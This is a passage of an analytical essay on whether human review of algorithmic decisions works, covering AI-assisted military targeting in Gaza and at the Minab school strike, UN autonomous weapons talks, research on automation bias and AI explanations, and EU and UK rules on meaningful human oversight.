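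The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix cautions that automation does not replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use. The text acknowledges that AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

Asked about the changes, a Pentagon official said that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This does not contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing current practice and the doctrine covers what forces may do later. The official did not define a critical operational decision, so it is unclear whether adding a building to a target list counts as one. The official also did not explain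 whether software "selects" a target when it recommends one and a person agrees.

Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September told lawmakers that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI supports, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The Pentagon's statement would be true whether the human in the loop is an officer who studies recent photographs of a building and asks who uses it, or one who only presses a button.

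The doctrine is not classified, but the newest public edition dates from 2018. The Pentagon may have good reasons to keep parts of it from adversaries. Even so, outsiders needed a leak to learn who is supposed to decide, a question that has nothing to do with how complex any model is.

### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known claims about human review of military AI concern Israel's war in Gaza. In November 2023 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, on the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings and other structures to attack. In April 2024 he reported on Lavender, a system that he said marks people. It gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.

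Abraham based the Lavender report on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and been directly involved with these systems. They told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. Officers described spending about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that he was a man. They did not have to find out why the software had marked him or look at the underlying intelligence.

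The system reportedly marked 37,000 people, and the army did not attack all of them. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At 20 minutes each, the review would take more than 12,000 hours. This calculation is hypothetical, but it shows why an army might want to shorten the review once software could produce names so quickly.

The officers also told Abraham that the army had checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time. If that rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people would have had little or no connection to a militant group. A sample of that size gives a fairly precise estimate, but only of how often Lavender correctly identified members of Hamas. One source complained that the developers had trained Lavender on a loose definition of a Hamas operative,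 which included civil-defence workers. If so, the checkers might have counted some people whom the law of war protects as correct identifications.

The Israeli army denied the central claims. It told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal definitions. It had been more open about the Gospel in 2023, when it said on its website that the system produces recommendations for an analyst, and that the aim is for the machine's recommendation to match the analyst's identification completely.

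Some of this dispute may be about words, since software that cross-references intelligence on a person could also turn the results into a score. But the army and the officers also disagree about whether analysts actually checked each name. The six insiders' accounts are consistent, which makes them more credible than a single leak, but one journalist found all six, and they may not have seen how other units worked. The army's rules show only what it told analysts to do. Records of how long each analyst had a file open would help settle the matter, but they belong to the army. The 20 seconds and the 10 per cent error rate are therefore serious allegations that nobody has been able to verify independently.

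### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and other counts reach at least 168. The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, on land that had once belonged to the base.

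The building was publicly identifiable as a school. A wall separated it from the base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch, play markings and brightly painted walls. The school had a website and posted on social media.

Bloomberg gives the fullest account of what went wrong, in an article also published as the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that the main intelligence database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to that database. According to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, the New York Times reported that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite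 images that did not show the school. That report is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image, and only the investigators' files could explain the discrepancy.

The officials told Bloomberg that staff entered the site into Maven with other potential targets, and that it was among the recommended targets for the first day. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts took several minutes. Some staff at Central Command, which carried out the attack, relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. The officials did not know why those staff expected this.

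Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added functions that re-check the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. This shows that such checks were feasible, so it would now be hard to excuse leaving them out, though it does not prove that Palantir should have built them earlier.

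Nobody has publicly shown that AI played a part in choosing the school. The evidence comes from unnamed officials describing an unpublished investigation. They are well placed to know, and their account is detailed, but no named official has confirmed it and no supporting document is public. Even their account does not establish that AI caused the strike. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not show an AI system independently deciding to attack, and that Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, has said people kept final authority over targets.

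It is also unclear which part of Maven the officials meant. The platform stores and displays records, but it also contains models that recognise objects and rank targets. Military Times cites Defense Department data in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time. An error in recognising objects would not explain Minab, though, if the site's label was already wrong before staff entered it.

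The same label could have misled people working by hand. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA mistook the building for a Yugoslav military supply agency. The CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress that the databases officials used to check the target lacked the embassy's current address. In Minab, software may have contributed more by leaving people little time to notice the mistake, and by giving them the impression that something else would catch it, than by misidentifying the school. A slower process might still have missed the mistake.

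Former military officials told Semafor that humans were to blame for the strike, not AI. This is probably right but doesn't identify which humans. Analysts failed to update a record, planners worked to a compressed schedule, and senior officials cut the staff who checked for civilians. Elish's work suggests that blame could fall on whoever approved the last file, who may have had the least opportunity to find the mistake.

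### Secrecy after the strike

Military secrecy can hide an error that would be obvious to anyone with the file. If the officials are right, the crucial mistake at Minab was an old label in a database, which is no harder to understand than Idaho's spreadsheet. People outside the military cannot tell whether that is the whole explanation or whether a complex model also ranked the site for reasons nobody can follow. They lack Maven's recommendations and the results, so they cannot test the system as the Michigan researchers tested Epic's sepsis model.

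The families in Minab received no notice and have no appeal. A refused borrower in the United States can demand reasons, and the disabled people in Idaho won disclosure in court. But the US government can be sued for damages in its own courts only if it consents, and the law that gives this consent for most injuries excludes claims that arise abroad or from combat in wartime. The families therefore have no obvious way to make a judge order disclosure of a target file.

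Congress has struggled to find out how the school in Minab became a target. On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked whether the military had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, and whether a person had verified it. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that Representative Jason Crow wrote again on 13 October, asking when the Pentagon would publish its investigation. Two days later Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections. By 23 October the Pentagon had announced no date. In September officials had told Bloomberg that the investigation had been all but complete for several months, so the difficulty of the work does not explain the delay.

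The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, because it had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. The mission reached this judgement without settling what the software did. As with the banks, a forum can judge an institution's care without examining its model, but this forum cannot make the Pentagon answer. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* points out that the mission's report is not binding, although it could support later cases in international courts.

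The military has also lost much of its ability to find such errors. In 2022, after scrutiny of earlier strikes, it adopted a plan to prevent, track and investigate civilian harm. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) published a review of that plan in May. According to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026), the Inspector General found that meetings had stopped, staff had left or been reassigned, and some funding had ended, although nobody had formally decided the programme's future. The Inspector General concluded that the department may therefore not be complying with the civilian harm policy that federal law requires it to have.

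The Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, told a House committee that the department remained committed to the work and attributed some of the disruption to reorganisation. The Intercept (2026) quotes the former head of harm assessments at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence calling the review a "whitewash" that played down the damage. Both men have a stake in the dispute, but officials told Bloomberg that Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one. No member of any such team reviewed the Minab site, a check that was not mandatory but had become routine. The officials could not say whether such a check would have raised doubts about the school.

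The inspector general did not examine Maven or the Minab strike, so the review cannot show what caused the attack, but it is relevant to what happens afterwards. The military stopped funding a database that tracks civilian harm. The Intercept reports that, in the week the review came out, the commander in charge of the Iran war said the United States had no means of corroborating reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, which summarises an investigation by The Intercept's Nick Turse, describes an even plainer case of what Davies calls an accountability sink. When the monitoring group Airwars tried to send records of civilian casualties to Southern Command, which covers Latin America, the command replied that it had no infrastructure to deal with them.

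Truthout also reports that service members now use Maven and another AI tool, AskSage, to assess the civilian surroundings of a target. This could be useful if the tools draw on current information. Two reviewers who each miss one mislabelled site in ten will together miss about one in a hundred if their errors are independent. But if both rely on the same outdated record, they will tend to miss the same sites, and the second review adds little. A person looking at a recent photograph would be a more useful check on Maven's recommendations than Maven itself.

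### The case for using the software

People sometimes choose the wrong targets without AI. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after the military misidentified a man and his car. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, when radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. He authorised his men to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks AI that combined the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have prevented it.

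Minab supports this argument in one respect. Software could have compared the military's record with public maps and websites and warned a reviewer that the supposed Revolutionary Guard building was a school. Bloomberg reports that several targeting experts hope for automatic checks of this kind. Such a check needs no sophisticated judgement about war, and a computer can run it on 1,000 sites in the time a person takes to check a few.

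War on the Rocks goes further, proposing that AI act as a critic inside the targeting process and test each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. It would leave some decisions to people, such as when a lawyer concludes that an army could lawfully strike a commander but a policy adviser thinks it should not because the commander is taking part in secret ceasefire talks. Ramos similarly welcomes software that informs the person deciding, but opposes letting it decide in close combat, where soldiers have to infer what people intend.

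Even if software makes strikes more precise, it may not reduce civilian deaths, because it may also increase the number of strikes. Suppose an army choosing targets by hand attacks 300 sites and gets 2 per cent wrong, making six mistakes. With software it gets 1 per cent wrong but attacks 1,000 sites, making ten mistakes. Supporters could fairly reply that the faster campaign might end the war sooner and spare other lives. Nobody has published the figures needed to make this comparison for Maven.

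Software can also leave a better record than memory. A well-designed system could log which database entry it used, when somebody last updated it, who opened the file and for how long. An investigator at Minab could then check whether anyone had looked at a recent image, instead of asking exhausted staff months later what they remembered. After the Kabul strike, reviewers had to reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed. War on the Rocks warns that militaries will lose the ability to learn from such reviews if nobody can trace how AI nominates targets, and it insists that the systems remain auditable.

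The supporters are right that a log can reveal a careless approval even when the model's ranking is impossible to explain. But the log would belong to the institution whose conduct is in question. It is not publicly known whether Maven kept such records for the Minab strike, and if it did, they have not helped the families so far.

### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. They work by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

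He did not get one. The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November with a compromise, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). A group of government experts has two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach.

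The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement and stressed that a binding treaty remained possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. In October, 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument, so most governments evidently want to move faster than the consensus rule allows.

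Even that treaty might not have covered the strike on the school at Minab. The talks concern weapons that select and attack targets with little or no human intervention, but the retired general David Petraeus, who has no official role in the investigation, believes a person made the final decision to strike. If he is right, the weapon was an ordinary cruise missile that did not choose its own target. To regulate the software that reportedly recommended the site, governments would have to extend the treaty to decision-support systems or write separate rules for them.

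## Does a human reviewer restore judgement?

Insurers, lenders and the Pentagon answer criticism of their software by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. In human review, a person may approve, change or reject a system's output before or after it takes effect. A reviewer can correct the software only if she can tell its good recommendations from its bad ones, and Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks people mostly cannot.

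### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals on how people should oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen insist that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

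He starts from legislators' worry that an algorithm will make mistakes, or apply a rule rigidly to someone it does not fit. They therefore let agencies use one on condition that a person can overrule it. But most research finds that people follow wrong recommendations and reject right ones, and that training and explanations do not solve the problem. The condition therefore gives little protection, yet it still reassures legislators, so agencies can adopt systems that might otherwise have been unacceptable. When one of these systems fails, the agency can blame the official who was supposed to catch the mistake, which puts that official in Elish's moral crumple zone.

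Green gives the example of a Black man whom Detroit police arrested after a facial-recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The system's vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, and the force disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Because the chief and the vendors chose to put such an error-prone system into use, Green holds them more responsible than the investigators.

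He also finds a contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin ruling on COMPAS. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, so there is no reason to show a judge a score that may never change one.

A natural reply is that review can work if institutions design it well and measure the results. Green partly accepts this, though he calls it an open question how far better design could help. His main disagreement with current policy is about the burden of proof. Legislators assume that reviewers are effective unless someone shows otherwise. Green would require an agency to show by experiment that its reviewers can do the job, and then win public approval, before relying on them. That seems right where the agency can check the answers, as with face matches.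 It is harder to do when deciding how many hours of home care someone needs, because experts may disagree about the correct answer.

Green is less convincing about reviews that follow a complaint. He is right that they burden people whom the decision has already harmed. He also doubts that they improve decisions, because people are bad at judging algorithms, but a person who complains can tell the reviewer something new. Idaho's staff raised most of the care budgets they reviewed by hand, and Medicare Advantage insurers reverse most of the refusals they reconsider. Both groups could evidently recognise a mistake once somebody had pointed it out.

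### How accurate a reviewer has to be

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer overturns 30 per cent of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the right ones. She corrects 30 errors but also wrongly overturns 45 of the 900 correct recommendations, which leaves 115 errors. The agency would have made fewer mistakes without her, even though she is six times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one.

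| What the reviewer overturns | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 30% of wrong, 5% of right | 30 | 45 | 115 |
| 30% of wrong, 2% of right | 30 | 18 | 88 |
| 60% of wrong, 5% of right | 60 | 45 | 85 |
| 60% of wrong, 2% of right | 60 | 18 | 58 |

If there are nine right recommendations for every wrong one, a reviewer reduces the total number of errors only if she is more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one. For example, if she overturns 5 per cent of the right ones, she has to overturn more than 45 per cent of the wrong ones. In general, if a share *e* of the recommendations is wrong, and she overturns a share *c* of the wrong ones and *f* of the right ones, review reduces errors only when *c*/*f* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*.

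More accurate software makes the reviewer's job harder. When 2 per cent of recommendations are wrong, the ratio has to exceed 49. She also has less reason to look closely, since nearly every file she opens is fine. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that as AI becomes more reliable, organisations may find it harder and more costly to motivate people to oversee it.

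Counting errors treats them all as equally bad, which they rarely are. If the 1,000 recommendations are refusals of medical care, the reviewer restores care to 30 patients who need it, and the insurer pays for 45 unnecessary treatments. Her work is worthwhile if a wrongful refusal is more than one and a half times as bad as an unnecessary payment. Most patients would say it is far worse than that, but the insurer usually designs the review and may weigh the errors differently.

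### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias can make a reviewer accept a wrong recommendation or miss a problem because the system gave no warning. Green cites research in which London police judged a live facial-recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Other studies he cites found that the bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check.

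Recent research suggests that people with access to AI may also stop noticing their own doubts. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong. IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* reports that participants working alone were right 27.5 per cent of the time, while those with access to the AI were right 9.2 per cent of the time. In the first experiment, people working alone declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, and those with access to the AI declined 6 per cent. A reviewer who no longer feels unsure is unlikely to ask for another document or call the applicant.

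The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and its choice of questions means it cannot show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use. People also care less about film trivia than about their work. Small payments for right answers and penalties for wrong ones made participants more cautious but did not remove the effect.

People can also do harm by rejecting advice. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates, and that they were often harsher towards Black defendants than white defendants with the same score. Something similar may happen when people invest their own money. Swedroe, in *AI Meets DIY*, describes a study of 4,535 portfolios that an AI adviser recommended to its customers. After adjusting for risk, the portfolios customers bought did worse than those they passed over.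 But the study was observational, and some customers may have wanted to take more risk.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gives a more favourable picture of a judge's overrides. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Harvard Gazette, 2024) reports that researchers followed one judge's bail hearings for 30 months, with and without an algorithm's recommendations. The judge rejected slightly more than 30 per cent of the recommendations. The algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge because it recommended cash bail too often, but the judge was about equally accurate with and without it. The overrides therefore protected defendants from an overly harsh tool, though the county would apparently have lost little accuracy without it. It is hard to know how typical this is, because the trial included only one judge.

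Opacity can make a reviewer's task harder by hiding how reliable the advice is. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an AI recommended whether to classify the person in an image as over or under 21. The paper concludes that people who receive such advice from an opaque algorithm may not treat it as evidence of a known strength. A loan officer who sees only "high risk" has the same problem. If nine in ten such borrowers default, she needs a very good reason to approve one, but if two in ten do, a steady new job might be enough. The bank could tell her the default rate without revealing how the model works.

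### What explanations do to reviewers

Lawmakers often hope that a reviewer who can read the system's reasons will spot the bad ones. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, tested this with 228 evaluators and 48 real entries to a global competition for ideas to improve health care. The evaluators used five criteria to decide whether each entry should pass to the next round, with a timer set to two and a half minutes. They had no AI help for some entries, and for others they saw GPT-4's recommendation, either alone or with its written reasons.

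The table gives the percentage of decisions that matched GPT-4's recommendation, including those by evaluators who could not see it.

| GPT-4's recommendation | Not shown | Shown alone | Shown with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78 | 88 | 88 |
| Fail | 38 | 60 | 65 |
| All entries | 54 | 73 | 75 |

Showing evaluators the recommendation, with or without reasons, accounted for most of the change. The reasons mattered mainly when GPT-4 rejected an entry on a subjective criterion. In those cases, evaluators who saw the reasons followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often than those who saw the recommendation alone. Experts and non-experts responded similarly.

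Two analyses of the experiment disagree on whether explained advice is better than no advice, but in both, explanations made evaluators more compliant without making them more accurate. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, a later version of the paper, found that evaluators did better with either kind of AI help than with none, but that the written reasons did not improve decisions further. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that recommendations improved decisions only when given without reasons. Evaluators who saw the reasons rejected more of the ideas that an independent expert panel would have advanced.

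The evaluators had little time to check anything, and 156 of the 228 were students or recent graduates. A panel's opinion is also an imperfect measure of whether an idea is good. But the explanations resembled those that many commercial products now offer. GPT-4 wrote plausible justifications for its recommendations, not records of how it reached them. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar result from another large experiment. Written explanations somewhat increased people's reliance on AI predictions but did not substantially change how accurate people were.

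In one experiment, by contrast, written explanations helped people judge an AI's answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested different kinds of AI support on people answering questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. When people saw only the AI's answer, they agreed with it on 62.5 per cent of the questions it got right and answered correctly on 27.5 per cent of those it got wrong. With a written explanation from a language model, those figures rose to 89.2 and 47.5 per cent, and overall accuracy rose from 48.5 to 72.5 per cent.

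These figures imply that the AI was right about 60 per cent of the time. People who saw only its answers therefore did worse than the AI alone, and people who read the explanations did better. But if the second group had reviewed 1,000 recommendations of which only 100 were wrong, and had overruled right and wrong ones at the same rates as before, they would have corrected about 48 errors and added about 97, leaving the results less accurate than the AI's own.

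The explanations may have worked because an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check the reasoning. A loan officer can find an explanation convincing but have no way to test it, because a loan application does not show whether the borrower will repay.

Explanations can also fail to reveal discrimination. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) asked people to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time. The researchers had trained the AI to be biased against women. Some versions used the applicant's gender, while others marked applicants down for having attended a women's college. The explanation was a chart of how much each fact had counted for or against the applicant.

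The chart helped participants notice the bias when it showed gender, but not when it showed only the university. In both versions, it made them more likely to accept the biased predictions. When the bias was hidden behind the university, telling participants that the model favoured men and which universities were attended mostly by women led them to predict repayment for more of the disadvantaged applicants. A bank can give its staff this kind of warning only if it has tested the model for unequal results.

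People may also react to what an explanation mentions without judging whether the recommendation is right. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) asked participants to decide from short biographies whether people were professors or teachers. Everyone received the same AI recommendations, but the explanations highlighted gendered words for one group and job-related words for another. The group that saw gendered words overrode more of the recommendations that fitted gender stereotypes, whether or not those were correct, and neither group became more accurate.

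### What a real review requires

Reviewers need enough time to find a mistake. Cigna's doctors averaged 1.2 seconds on each PxDx refusal, and Israeli officers described approving Lavender's targets in about 20 seconds. An outsider without access to logs can often estimate the average time from staffing. For example, ten reviewers who each work seven hours a day have 4,200 minutes between them, so if they close 2,100 cases a day, they average two minutes per case. Logs are better because they show whether difficult cases took longer, although they can overstate review time if a reviewer leaves a file open during a break.

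A reviewer also needs information that the model lacks. The assessor who met the amputee in Arkansas had such information, but a reviewer who read only the software's inputs would not, and her agreement with the software would add little. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have modelled this problem, according to Sky News Arabia's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يوافقك.. وقد يزيد ثقتك بقرار خاطئ*. They found that a person and an AI together can do worse than either alone if they draw on much the same information and the person overlooks this. An auditor can compare the model's inputs with what appears on the reviewer's screen, then read a sample of her written reasons to see whether any mention a fact that was not among those inputs.

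Reviewers may have formal authority to disagree but find it hard to use. Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for each override. These rules may well discourage careless overrides, and Green thinks researchers should test whether they help. But if a reviewer can agree with one click, a tired reviewer will probably do that rather than take on the extra work of an override. An outsider can ask how many overrides supervisors refused, and whether reviewers ever have to justify agreeing.

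The institution must not punish reviewers for overriding the system. naviHealth reportedly had a target for lengths of stay, which would have given its coordinators a reason to follow the prediction even if nobody forbade them to depart from it. Records of appraisals, bonuses and dismissals can show whether staff who override often fare worse than colleagues with similar cases, and whether reviewers who read carefully get into trouble for being slow. Former employees may be more willing than current ones to talk about this.

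Better design can help once these conditions are in place. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a tool for assessing documents that makes reviewers complete their own evaluation before they see the AI's, then shows the two side by side. Green mentions experiments in which asking people for a preliminary decision improved the results. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) discusses systems that present evidence for and against a conclusion and leave the decision to the person. Both approaches take more effort, so an institution that bought software to save staff time may not want them. It could still use them for decisions where a mistake would do the most harm.

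### What override rates can and cannot show

Regulators sometimes treat a reviewer's constant agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the review is a formality. Green cites European and British guidance warning that if people agree with an algorithm too often, regulators should regard its decisions as fully automated. In the SCHUFA case, banks almost always refused applicants with poor scores, which helped to show that the score was the real decision.

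A low override rate proves nothing by itself. If 2 per cent of a system's recommendations are wrong and a careful reviewer catches every one, her override rate is 2 per cent, the same as that of a colleague who rejects every fiftieth file without reading it. Higher rates are just as ambiguous. In the example of 1,000 recommendations, the reviewer who left 115 errors overturned 75 recommendations. Overturning 75 wrong ones would have left 25 errors, while overturning 75 at random would have left about 160.

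The override rate is more informative when compared with how often reviewers would disagree if they could not see the recommendation. In the competition study, evaluators' decisions differed from GPT-4's 46 per cent of the time when they couldn't see its recommendation and 27 per cent when they saw it without reasons, so seeing the recommendation changed many decisions. An insurer could measure this effect by hiding the software's output from its doctors in a random sample of cases.

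That comparison shows how much the software influences people, but not whether the influence is good. To find out, the institution could mix in fictional cases with known errors, much as airport X-ray machines insert images of weapons into pictures of real luggage. If reviewers caught 18 of 60 planted errors, the estimated catch rate would be 30 per cent, give or take about 12 percentage points. Independent experts would also have to re-examine a sample of the real recommendations that reviewers overturned, because a reviewer who rejected every recommendation would catch every planted error.

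### What European and British law require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The EU has postponed this and other duties for high-risk systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires institutions using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

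These provisions address authority directly and information partly. They set no minimum time per case, though a court could decide that "support" includes enough time, and they do not mention penalties for staff who disagree. Making reviewers aware of automation bias may not help much, given Green's evidence that the bias persists after training. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) finds a similar gap in oversight research, some of which calls for "preventing automation bias" without explaining how.

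Article 14 is stricter about identifying people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for policing and border control. If two reviewers like the one in the first example worked independently and either could reject a match, they would catch 51 of 100 false matches instead of 30. They would also reject about 88 of 900 true matches, which is reasonable if the alternative is arresting the wrong person.

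The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 does not generally require a human reviewer. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, the institution must tell the people affected about it, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. The Act also lets institutions make solely automated decisions more freely than before, except where the decisions rely on sensitive data such as health records.

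A British lender can therefore avoid these particular duties by having a loan officer take part in each refusal, so it has a reason to involve one even if she doesn't improve the decisions. Her involvement must be "meaningful", which should rule out an officer who approves everything unread, but the Act does not define the word. It only requires anyone applying the test to consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, meaning automated analysis of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement, and these could require evidence that reviewers have enough time and catch a reasonable share of errors.

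## Can an opaque model be explained or tested well enough to be challenged?

When a reviewer misses a mistake, the person affected may have to challenge the model itself. She could demand an explanation of how it reached its result, or ask for evidence that its results are generally right. Defenders of opaque models think good evidence of accuracy can make an explanation unnecessary, and they cite medicine as an example.

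### Testing instead of explaining

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium steadies people's moods. They had good reason to use both because patients got better. Surgeons once treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible because they had a convincing explanation of why this should stop it from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that less drastic operations worked just as well.

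The argument's premises are that medical knowledge is too patchy to trust an explanation over a result, and that a trial can establish how well something works even if nobody knows why. The same should be true of software that reads scans. If a hospital insists on a simpler model that its doctors can follow, and that model is less accurate, the hospital will miss diseases that the opaque model would have detected.

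This defence depends on regulators approving a model only for the tasks on which researchers have tested it, and requiring both trials against ordinary care and further checks once it is in use. Hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model without any of these safeguards.

Testing a model works only where somebody can observe the right outcome. A bank sees whether its borrowers repay, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Hospital records can mislead in a similar way. One neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care and the extra treatment had saved many of them. A hospital that used this rating to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma.

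Checking the network against past records would not have exposed the problem, because its ratings agreed with the records. The researchers noticed it because a readable model trained on the same patients showed the same pattern. Defenders of opaque models correctly reply that the real mistake is using the records to answer a question they are unsuited to, but people are more likely to notice such a mistake if they can read the model.

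### Are people any easier to understand?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, defend opaque models on grounds of consistency. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces their argument to two premises: that opaque AI is at least as transparent as a human decision-maker, and that, if so, it is a mistake to demand more transparency from AI.

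To support the first premise, Zerilli and colleagues point out that people often do not know why they decided as they did. They quote a researcher who thinks a well-dressed young applicant is more likely to get a loan from a human credit checker than an "unshaven, dishevelled bloke". The checker would probably give some other reason and believe it. In one experiment, people chose which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, and the researchers then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most did not notice the swap and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

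Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to an explanation, but they object to explanations that describe a model's internal workings. Nobody asks a loan officer to describe how her brain works. She explains a decision in a few sentences about what she believed and what she was trying to achieve, and *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* recommends explanations of that sort for software too. This seems right for most applicants, who couldn't use the contents of 400 decision trees.

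But a loan officer who gives a reason also commits herself to it. If she refuses one applicant for a short employment record and accepts the next with a shorter one, colleagues can ask her why. In follow-ups to the photograph experiment, people tended to keep choosing the face they had defended, so giving reasons had affected their later choices. When a separate program writes an explanation for a model, the explanation doesn't affect the model's decision on the next applicant.

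Hill disputes the second premise, arguing that human thinking, however obscure, is fairly stable and similar from person to person, whereas AI systems vary widely, change fast, and might discriminate in new ways that are harder to spot. He gives no evidence that they do, and some of his examples concern AI destroying humanity rather than routine decisions such as loan approvals. The difference in scale supports his conclusion better. A prejudiced loan officer affects the applicants she deals with, while a bank's model applies the same pattern to every applicant. That justifies more checks on the model, though they need not be explanations.

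### Software as a witness

A third defence is that software can be easier to question than a person. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) accept that nobody can work out what a learned model will do by reading its code, but they argue that courts do not need to. To decide whether an employer or lender has discriminated, a court has to find out what caused a gap between groups. If the gap is between men and women, the decision rule may use sex directly, the developers may have chosen a target or data that disadvantage women, or the gap may come from differences that arose elsewhere, such as unequal schooling.

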